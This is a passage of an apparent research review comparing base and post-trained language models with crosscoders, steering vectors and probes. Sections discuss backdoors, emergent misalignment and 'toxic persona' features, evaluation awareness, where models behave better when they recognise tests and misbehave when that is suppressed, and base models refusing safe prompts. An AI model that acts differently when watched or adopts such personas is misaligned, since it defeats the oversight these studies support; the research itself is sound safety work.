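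Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they had captured similar amounts of the difference between the models. They divided it among their latents differently, though. When the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 latents were ranked by relative norm difference, the top half closed 50% of the gap over tokens 2 to 10 and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, that ranking did not identify the important latents, but a ranking by latent scaling did.

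The crosscoder fails to capture much of the chat model's behaviour. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over whole answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction had. (The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because KL divergence isn't additive across parts of an activation.) On the early tokens, it closed less than half as much of the gap as the reconstruction had. The crosscoder therefore describes the start of the chat model's answers much better than the rest. New features that matter later in an answer could be in the part it fails to reconstruct, and counting latents would miss them.

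About 40% of the 134 chat-only latents are active mainly on the chat template, the special markers that show where a user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. These markers also affect the model's output. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed as much of the gap as the best half of the latents did, or slightly more. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches the last marker, so the activation there can summarize what kind of answer to give.

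This makes the template a poor place to look for proof of new features. Its markers appear rarely or never in pretraining data, so pretraining does little to train a base model to compute anything useful at them. A chat model could compute an old feature, such as "this request is harmful", at a marker where the base model never computes it, and the crosscoder would then probably learn a chat-only latent for that feature.

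### A new feature or an old one in a new place?

Latent scaling does not solve this problem. In the three-latent description of refusal, the chat-only latent is active only on text C, where the base model's refusal feature is inactive. The ratio is therefore 0, and latent scaling classifies the latent as fully chat-specific. But the base model has the same feature, along the same direction, on texts A and B. Even an ideal crosscoder, with no shrinkage or decoupling, would give an old feature a chat-only latent if post-training made the feature active on new texts.

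Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish features learned in chat training from existing ones whose activation pattern has shifted. The 134 latents could therefore be new features or existing ones that have drifted.

One of the team's checks provides weak evidence for new features. If a chat-only latent were an old feature in a new place, another latent might represent the same direction where the base model uses it. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. But the dictionary may lack a latent for the old feature, or may have split it among several. The check would also miss an old feature that turned by 30° during post-training, because the cosine of 30° is 0.87.

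A variant called the tied crosscoder allows for changes in timing. It gives each feature three activations, one for when it is active in both models and one for each model alone, and uses the same pair of directions throughout:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j (f_j^{\text{shared}} + f_j^{\text{base}})\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j (f_j^{\text{shared}} + f_j^{\text{chat}})\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

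A first test on Gemma 2 2B found no feature that was active only in the chat model, but some features were active on different text in the two models. One feature marked the end of an exchange. It was active on the line break before the user's next turn in the base model and on a special marker in the chat model. Another was active on legal and medical disclaimers in the base model and on refusals in the chat model. However, the crosscoder's loss put an extra penalty on separate activations, which encourages it to merge different concepts, so the test probably overstates how much the chat model reuses the base model's features.

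### Changes in the features that both models share

Even if almost all latents are shared, post-training may have changed how the model represents or uses them. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat directions, but only 61% did in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders compared the same models, so the evidence that shared features keep their directions depends quite heavily on which crosscoder is used.

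The training method may matter as well. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models with six kinds of preference training and sorted crosscoder latents by length and by the angle between their two directions. They report that DPO tended to rotate shared features, ORPO weakened them, and two other methods mostly preserved them, but the pattern varied between model families. ORPO also cut the Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so some of the change in that model's features is probably damage.

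Measuring how often each model uses a shared feature is harder, because a crosscoder computes one activation for all its models. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a way to do this for a student model before and after distillation, using crosscoders trained on the two versions of the student and its teacher. Entering one version's activation and leaving the other version's slot empty would not work, because the two versions were so similar that training had fixed only the sum of their encoder weights, $S = W_{\text{before}} + W_{\text{after}}$, and left the difference close to its random starting value.

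Their "swap readout" puts the same student activation in both slots and keeps the teacher's activation fixed. When they replace student version $s$ with version $s'$, the input to the latents changes by

$$S\,(h_{s'} - h_s)$$

A latent can now switch on or off only because the student's own activation has changed, not because of the arbitrary difference between the encoders or the teacher's contribution.

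Yu and colleagues applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from three different teachers. No latent became specific to the distilled student. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 latents that were mostly specific to them, and the student did not acquire these. For 98.2% to 99.6% of frequently used latents, activation frequency changed by less than 20%.

Although these rates were stable, about one in ten of the latents active on a given token changed. With one teacher, the largest changes included latents for words that mark a turn in reasoning. A latent for "Wait" was active 35% less often after distillation, close to the teacher's 34% reduction. In a related experiment, supervised fine-tuning before distillation raised average accuracy on mathematics problems from 17.6% to 22.0%. When the researchers imposed the corresponding shifts on the latents of a student without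 this fine-tuning, its accuracy came close to that of the fine-tuned student, even though its weights had not changed. Applying the same shifts to shuffled latents did not help.

This is the most direct crosscoder evidence that further training re-weights old features. But it comes from a single small student, and one of the three teachers barely changed that student, so there was little to find in that case. The crosscoder is also biased toward shared latents, which makes new features harder to detect. Other kinds of training may have different effects. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a crosscoder to compare a base model with its fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning successors. Yu and colleagues cite it as finding that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions introduces new features. But it identifies them by the lengths of decoder directions, so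 an old feature in a new place could again be mistaken for a new one.

### Dictionaries that look only for differences

A crosscoder uses most of its capacity to represent what the two models have in common. To avoid this, Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE directly on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. An SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. They concluded that crosscoders may not be the right default for comparing models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

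A difference SAE is better at capturing what changed, but it is no better at showing whether a feature is new. If both models represent each feature along the same direction $w_i$, then

$$h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i (f_i^{\text{chat}} - f_i^{\text{base}})\, w_i$$

A feature that the base model lacks looks the same as one that is merely inactive in the base model on this text. Telling them apart would require searching other text for cases where the base model's activations vary meaningfully along $w_i$.

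Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing, is particularly hard for ordinary crosscoders. The new behaviour affects few tokens and adds little to the reconstruction error, so shared latents use up the budget. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March, set aside 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a second term to the loss,

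$$\big\|(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}) - (D^{\text{tuned}} - D^{\text{orig}})\, z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

where the columns of $D$ are each model's decoder directions and $z_\Delta$ contains only the latents in the reserved part. They also trained on answers written by both models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more frequent in the data.

Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that could steer the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models it was tested on. These models had known changes, such as false beliefs or a habit of giving harmful advice. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. In a comparison between a model and an identical copy of itself, every latent in the reserved part had nearly equal lengths in both. This test is easy to pass because identical models have no differences for the crosscoder to learn.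 Comparing two copies fine-tuned on different harmless text would be a harder test.

Steering along these directions often produced the fine-tuned behaviour in the original model too. One fine-tuned model had learned the false belief that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues steered it along the recovered direction. The original model's later layers could evidently already turn that direction into the behaviour. This is consistent with fine-tuning reusing an existing feature, but it does not show that the original model ever activated the direction by itself.

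Crosscoders can also compare models that were not trained from the same base model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (February 2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary in advance into a shared part and one part exclusive to each model. A model's exclusive latents had no decoder connection to the other model. They compared Llama and Qwen chat models and found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

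On artificial data, this design found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents they found when comparing real models did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. They also stress that "exclusive" describes a representation. Llama may well contain information about the Communist Party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

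The design suits base and chat models less well. In preliminary tests on a model and its fine-tuned successor, near-copies of the same feature appeared in both exclusive parts, much like the symmetry in the Claude comparisons. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 36 crosscoders of this type with 12 standard ones on a base model and a successor trained to use tools. The two types had indistinguishable reconstruction errors, and their effects on the base model's tool use were statistically indistinguishable. Dividing the dictionary in advance also fixes the number of exclusive latents, so that number can't show how many features post-training created.

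## Which trained-in behaviours use features the base model already had?

A crosscoder can find a latent that matters only in the chat model, but this doesn't show whether the base model uses the same feature on other text. Case studies of single behaviours can sometimes answer that question. Researchers pick a behaviour that appeared after training, find a direction linked to it, and look for that direction in an earlier checkpoint. The best evidence comes from computing a direction from the base model's activations, adding it to the later model's activations, and finding that the later model's behaviour changes. Few studies include this test. Some compare the final model with an early stage of post-training instead of the base model, and some show only that a feature became more active.

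### Backtracking

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering. Partway through, they often backtrack, which means they write "Wait", drop their current approach and try another. To find where backtracking comes from, Ward and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers collected the reasoning model's solutions to 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then fed the same solutions to both models. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average over the solutions as a whole. Those tokens usually fall at the start of the previous sentence, so the resulting vector can't simply represent the word "Wait".

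The steering vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is an angle of about 42°. It's hard to say how much of that angle is a real rotation without knowing how closely two estimates from the same model would agree.

Ward and colleagues tested some simpler explanations for the backtracking vector's effect. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but the backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect. It also had a larger effect than vectors computed from other kinds of reasoning step. The base model's vector did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but" when multiplied by the output weights. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking.

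This is causal evidence that the reasoning model responds to a direction the base model already had. We know much less about what that direction represents. It is active across much of the text, and some backtracking happens without it, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that act together. The negative result in the base model is also limited, because the score counted only the words "wait" and "hmm" and would have missed doubt expressed in other words.

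### Misaligned personas

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It is a useful case because nobody trains for the wider behaviour, so it has to come from somewhere else.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for SAE latents that could push the original model towards misalignment. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona" latent. Among pretraining documents, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's safety training, it was most active on those meant to make the model play a different character.

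Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features in models without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned their rate of misaligned answers to nearly its original level. The team also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

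Adding the backtracking direction to the base model had no visible effect, so training had to connect that direction to the behaviour in the later layers. The persona features, by contrast, could already produce misaligned answers before the harmful fine-tuning, which only had to make them more active.

The evidence for a link to pretraining is less direct than the steering results. Documents that activate a latent show what it responds to but not when the model learned it, because a chat model's activations on a villain's speech can also reflect what it learned after pretraining. Still, pretraining text contains many villains, and it would be surprising if a model needed post-training to represent them.

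### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic chat model. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed directions that varied a lot on emotionally neutral text.

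These directions affect the finished model's behaviour. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Steering along the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering along the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's activation without steering predicted the model's preferences.

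To see what post-training had changed, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same directions to the base model. They gave both models emotionally neutral prompts and difficult ones, such as a question about how the model feels about being retired, and measured the activation on the colon after "Assistant", just before the answer begins. The two models' emotion scores correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones, so the base model's scores account for about 69% and 45% of the variation in the post-trained model's scores.

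After post-training, directions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" scored higher, while "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" scored lower. The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on difficult prompts, which the researchers interpreted as a general shift in the model's emotional representations.

There is a less interesting way to get the same correlation. Suppose post-training adds one fixed vector $c$ to every activation at the colon, perhaps because the final model has learned what that marker means. If $v_e$ is the direction for emotion $e$, its projection then changes by

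$$v_e \cdot (h + c) - v_e \cdot h = v_e \cdot c$$

The change is the same for every prompt, whatever $c$ represents, so a high correlation between the two sets of changes isn't evidence that the shift is about emotion. Better evidence is that the pattern makes sense and fits the answers. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model's reply was that it was flattered, and the final model's reply was that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

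The steering experiments are causal evidence about the final model, but the comparison with the base model is correlational. Sofroniew and colleagues also assumed that the directions kept their meaning through post-training, without measuring whether the directions had moved. The high correlations support that assumption, at least roughly, because they would be hard to explain if the base model represented these emotions along unrelated directions.

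### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If they behave better when they recognise this, the test results are a less reliable guide to how they will behave in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with that model, includes one of the more detailed attempts to trace this recognition through training.

Anthropic trained an SAE on middle-layer activations from one post-training snapshot and checked that it reconstructed activations from other snapshots about as well. The team then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten features that rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety. Feature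 activations hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining.

Some features became less active on the same tests. One responds to mystical and often harmful AI personas, and another to jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took these declines as a sign that alignment had really improved, because they suggest that training inhibited alternative personas.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, the team steered against them on 100 prompts. Without steering, the final model said in more than 80% of cases that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the chosen directions made it mention tests less often. For some directions, misconduct also rose, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misconduct. So these features influence behaviour, though even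 with the strongest effect, the model misbehaved slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time.

However, in 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot, the features' activations only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned when the model hadn't mentioned a test.

The baseline here is a model already in post-training, so the comparison shows that these features grew stronger but not that the base model had them. They probably formed in pretraining, given the text that activates them: one responds to "lorem ipsum" placeholder text and another to discussions on the website LessWrong. But an SAE trained on a single snapshot of a model is poorly suited to finding features that form later, since it has no latents for them.

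The next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed a different pattern. In its system card, Anthropic again ranked the features that changed most between an early snapshot and the final model. On three tests of misconduct, a feature for storytelling prose was among those that rose most, and several features for harmful content fell. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as low-stakes fiction, but calls the significance unclear. Anthropic also checked hand-picked features for evaluation awareness and deception on transcripts from reinforcement learning, and found no substantial rise during training.

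When prompts asked the model to help deceive a user, two of the three features that rose most were ones that respond to prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document or web page to override the model's real ones. Anthropic guesses that the model had learned to decline these requests by treating them like prompt injections. If so, post-training extended an existing feature to a new kind of request, but Anthropic didn't test this with an intervention.

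Later system cards give more reason to doubt that a model's statements reveal what it represents internally. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely separate tests from real use. Anthropic also finds that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being evaluated but doesn't always express it. These results describe finished models, so they can't show which features came from pretraining.

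### Evaluation awareness across published checkpoints

The OLMo models are more useful for that question because their developers publish the base model and each later stage. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction separately at each of four checkpoints of OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between paired prompts, using 16 pairs from Hua et al. (2025) that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. They then used the direction to separate real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

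The base models' directions already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation, and later stages changed it little. The directions from the three post-trained checkpoints were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was much lower, at 0.72 (about 44°) in the smaller model and 0.83 (about 34°) in the larger. Since every checkpoint was given the same 16 pairs, sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. Part of it could come from the chat format, which the base model was never trained to use.

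Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge 3,000 answers from each checkpoint for signs that the model thought it was being tested. These are the shares with any sign at all:

| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Steering towards the evaluation side increased such remarks at every stage, including in the base models. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew with training. Heidari and colleagues describe this as the general trend in their abstract, but their 32B results don't fit it. At 32B, the base model responded most strongly, the effect shrank after supervised fine-tuning, and it partly recovered in the reasoning model. All the effects at 32B were also smaller than the smallest at 7B.

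For individual prompts, the internal score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The highest rank correlation in any of the six models studied was 0.19, and in most of them a random direction did at least as well. But remarks about testing are so rare that the correlation could never have been high. If a fraction $p$ of answers contains such a remark, even a score that ranks all of those answers on top reaches only

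$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For the 7B reasoning model, with $p = 0.032$, the maximum is about 0.31. The observed value was 0.16, compared with 0.12 for random directions. This result is weak, but it doesn't show that the representation and the remarks are unrelated.

Studies also use "evaluation awareness" to mean different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that they were barely correlated. The Claude features respond to fakery and fiction, while the OLMo direction comes from sentences that mention an evaluator. The OLMo result shows that some distinction between users and evaluators existed before post-training. It doesn't show whether the Claude features did too, and the Claude comparison can't settle this because it started from a partly post-trained model.

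### Refusal

Base models sometimes refuse requests even before post-training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, counted refusal phrases in base models' answers to XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.0% of them, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4%, and Qwen3 8B refused 17.2%. Galichin and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text of Qwen models contains many conversations, which would fit Qwen's higher rate.

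Nguyen and colleagues then trained each base model to refuse harmful requests, using three separate methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that first explained why the request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a preference method. For every resulting model they computed a refusal direction as a difference of means over 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

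Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three model families, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with explanations. Recalculating the directions on random subsets of the prompts gave cosine similarities above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. Most of the differences between directions are therefore too large to be sampling error.

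The researchers also tested which components caused refusals. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's preference for a refusal over a compliant answer. A value of 1 means that replacing this component was enough to switch the model to its harmless-prompt behaviour, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative value means the component had been working against refusal. The components with the largest effects were:

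| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with explanations | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | one attention head, against refusal (−0.33) | one MLP layer, for refusal (+0.90) | several MLP layers, no dominant one |
| Gemma 2 9B | many components, all for refusal (+0.24 to +0.47) | one MLP layer, against refusal (−0.44) | many components, all for refusal (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3 8B | late MLP layers, for refusal | one MLP layer, against refusal (−0.36) | one MLP layer, for refusal (+0.48) |

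Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with explanations consistently produces a distinct refusal mechanism. The table shows a distinct mechanism in all three model families, but not the same one in each. A single MLP layer has the largest effect in every family, and that layer promotes refusal in Llama but opposes it in the other two.

Another problem with the ORPO comparison is that the training data changed along with the method. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts, but ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts drawn from the safety data. The two kinds of fine-tuning are easier to compare with each other, since they differ mainly in the explanations.

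Timing could account for some of the remaining difference. After training with explanations, the Gemma and Qwen models write out their reasoning before every answer, so at the end of the prompt they are about to start an explanation, while the other models are about to write the first word of a refusal. But timing is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the Llama model's direction also changed, even though it often responded to directly harmful requests with a refusal and no visible reasoning.

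A distinct mechanism may still use only features the base model already had. For example, a model that has just written "this request is harmful" can base its refusal on that sentence, and a base model can presumably also continue such a sentence with a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues think the models inherited their concept of harm from pretraining, because replacing first-layer activations affected refusal in nearly every model. This isn't strong evidence, since replacing such early activations may do little more than replace the prompt.

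Evidence from dictionaries is also inconclusive. Galichin and colleagues could reconstruct only part of a refusal direction from base-model latents, and the refusal latents that Minder and colleagues found only in the chat model could be features the base model already had, appearing in new places. The most defensible reading is that post-training builds the connection from harmfulness to refusal, that this connection depends on the training method, and that nobody has shown whether it needs new features.

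### Amplified, newly triggered, suppressed or new

The cases fall into four groups. Post-training makes an amplified feature more active and a suppressed one less active. A "newly triggered" feature is an old one that post-training connects to a new situation or effect.

| Group | Case | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Toxic and deceptive personas after harmful fine-tuning | the model before that fine-tuning | causal |
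| Amplified | Fake and fictional content on tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | an early post-training snapshot | causal for behaviour, correlational for the change |
| Amplified | The difference between users and evaluators in OLMo 3 | the base model | steering works at every stage |
| Amplified | "Brooding" and "gloomy" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the base model | correlational |
| Newly triggered | Backtracking | the base model | causal, in one model |
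| Newly triggered | Prompt-injection features on requests to deceive, in Claude Opus 4.5 | an early post-training snapshot | correlational |
| Suppressed | "Playful" and "exuberant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the base model | correlational |
| Suppressed | Harmful AI personas in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | an early post-training snapshot | correlational |
| Apparently new | Refusal after fine-tuning with explanations | the base model and other training methods | causal for the components, not for new features |

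Only the backtracking study took a direction from a base model and used it to produce the trained behaviour in the successor. Among the causal studies, it is also the only one where training clearly changed a feature's effect and not just its strength.

### Why the cases favour reuse

Researchers chose most of these behaviours because they already had a name for them, and then looked for a precursor, which makes reuse easy to find. A base model is trained on a lot of text about doubt, villains, sadness and exams, so it probably has some feature related to each. A behaviour with no counterpart in human writing would be harder to notice and name, and much less likely to become a case study.

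A difference of means always gives a direction, whether or not the model has a single feature for the behaviour. Ward and colleagues picked the layer and token window that worked best in the reasoning model, and Heidari and colleagues judged each model by its best layer. Both choices are defensible, but they make a positive result more likely.

Ranking all features by how much they changed, as Anthropic did, is less selective, but people still decide which results deserve attention. The Sonnet 4.5 card lists the top ten rising features for each of four misconduct tests, and the four features Anthropic chose to study fill 10 of those 40 places. Many of the other places go to features for document formatting, code and word fragments. A feature labelled as sexual roleplay appears in three of the lists and ranks first on the financial crimes test, but Anthropic didn't choose it for study. It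 may respond to roleplay in general, which would support Anthropic's interpretation, or its label may be wrong.

A fairer test would fix the list of behaviours before anyone looked inside the model, and would include some arbitrary ones, such as the sleeper agent repeating a fixed phrase when a tag appears. Researchers would also run the same search for behaviours that training had not produced. If they found equally convincing precursors for those, finding one for backtracking or refusal would be much weaker evidence that training had built on it.

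## Does a probe trained on the base model work after post-training?

An auditor can reuse a base-model probe if it still ranks inputs correctly when applied, unchanged, to the post-trained model. Probes for properties of the input, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true, mostly still work. But some were already unreliable on the base model, and post-training did not fix that.

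### One probe, two successors

Tsatsos tested four base models and two successors of each. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from the base model by distillation, and the other was the developer's own chat model. He fitted a probe for harmful requests on the base model and applied it at the same layer of both successors. He also scaled the successors' activations with the base model's means and standard deviations, so he adjusted nothing for the new models.

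Tsatsos sorted XSTest's prompts into eight groups, keeping safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words together. He trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, so every test used types of prompt that were new to the probe. These are the average AUCs over the eight rounds, with the angle by which the difference of class means had turned:

| Base model | Probe on the base | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refitted | Angle | Chat: frozen | Chat: refitted | Angle |
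|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The changes in the frozen probe's AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, a benchmark made by others, using 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. There the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

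The test used so few XSTest prompts that it could have missed small losses. For the distilled maths model, the 95% interval includes losses as large as 0.045. That interval is too narrow, because the eight rounds share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four model families is better evidence than any single interval.

A frozen probe can match its base-model score after post-training and still do worse than a probe refitted on the new model. On XSTest, the refitted probe beat the frozen one in all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, the frozen probe scored 0.053 higher on the 14B chat model than on the base model, but still 0.06 lower than a refitted probe. The maths chat model was an exception, with the frozen probe scoring 0.763 and the refitted one 0.735.

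Tsatsos gave every model the raw prompt without a chat template. This keeps template differences out of the comparison, but chat models normally run with a template, and a probe might transfer less well when one is used. All four distilled models also came from the same recipe.

### Why large rotations cost so little

The angle of rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The four distilled models had rotations of 30° to 35° and AUC changes of −0.011 to +0.010. Two chat models had rotations of only 17°, and their AUCs rose by 0.027 and 0.006.

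Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety to test whether the harmfulness direction had moved unusually far. Thirty-five were differences of means, one for each of the $\binom{8}{4}/2 = 35$ ways to split eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three used labels for whether a prompt starts with "How", whether any word but the first is capitalised, and whether the prompt is longer than the median.

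In three model families, distillation turned the harmfulness direction slightly further than the directions from all 35 splits, and in the fourth, slightly less. The direction for prompt length turned further in every family. Distillation therefore seems to have rotated directions in general, rather than the harmfulness direction specifically. Sampling error doesn't explain the rotations, since correcting for it changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

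On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept more separation than the $\cos\theta$ rule for round clouds predicts. One likely reason is that a fitted probe doesn't point exactly along the difference of means. Suppose that difference is (2, 1, 0) in the base model, and the second coordinate is so noisy that the probe uses only the first. If distillation changes the difference to (2, 0, 1), it has rotated by 37°, with a cosine of 4/5. But the gap along the first coordinate is still 2, so the probe works as well as before if the noise there hasn't changed.

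Tsatsos suggests a similar explanation but calls the pattern exploratory. The chat models don't clearly show the pattern, since their frozen probes kept more than $\cos\theta$ in two families and less in the other two.

### Harmful requests or alarming words?

A probe that only detects certain words would probably still work well after post-training, because the chat model has to represent the words in its prompt. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that a probe detects harm rather than just those words.

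Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that many such probes detect surface patterns. They trained probes on common sets of malicious and benign prompts, and the probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate too. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, and they flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

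Their probes also caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful datasets. This result is harder to interpret, because low accuracy at a fixed threshold could mean either that the probe ranks prompts badly or that its threshold is in the wrong place.

Training on XSTest makes the word shortcut less useful, and Tsatsos's text-only classifier, which counts sequences of three to five characters, trailed the base-model probes there by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead shrank:

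| Base model | Probe on OR-Bench | Lead over the text-only classifier (0.640) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.20 |

So at least part of the advantage on XSTest was specific to that test set. Counting characters is also a weak baseline. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) transferred probes between unrelated chat models and compared them with two text-only classifiers on XSTest. The transferred probes reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that counts words and 0.73 for one built on a small sentence-embedding model, so in this setup the probes had a large advantage even over the stronger baseline. Alpman and Altun ran the models with their chat templates and used the activation at the last token, which may be a better place to detect harmfulness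 than the end of a raw prompt.

### Telling a bad probe from a bad transfer

Running a frozen probe on the base model with the same prompts helps show which of its mistakes on a successor were already there before post-training. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts that look alarming on the base models, so post-training can't have caused those false alarms. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. The AUC hardly changed, so the increase reflects the threshold failing to transfer more than the probes getting worse at ranking prompts.

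The probes did much better on easier prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy" and separated these from toxic prompts with an AUC of at least 0.944. An evaluation whose only harmless prompts were ordinary instructions would have missed most of the problem.

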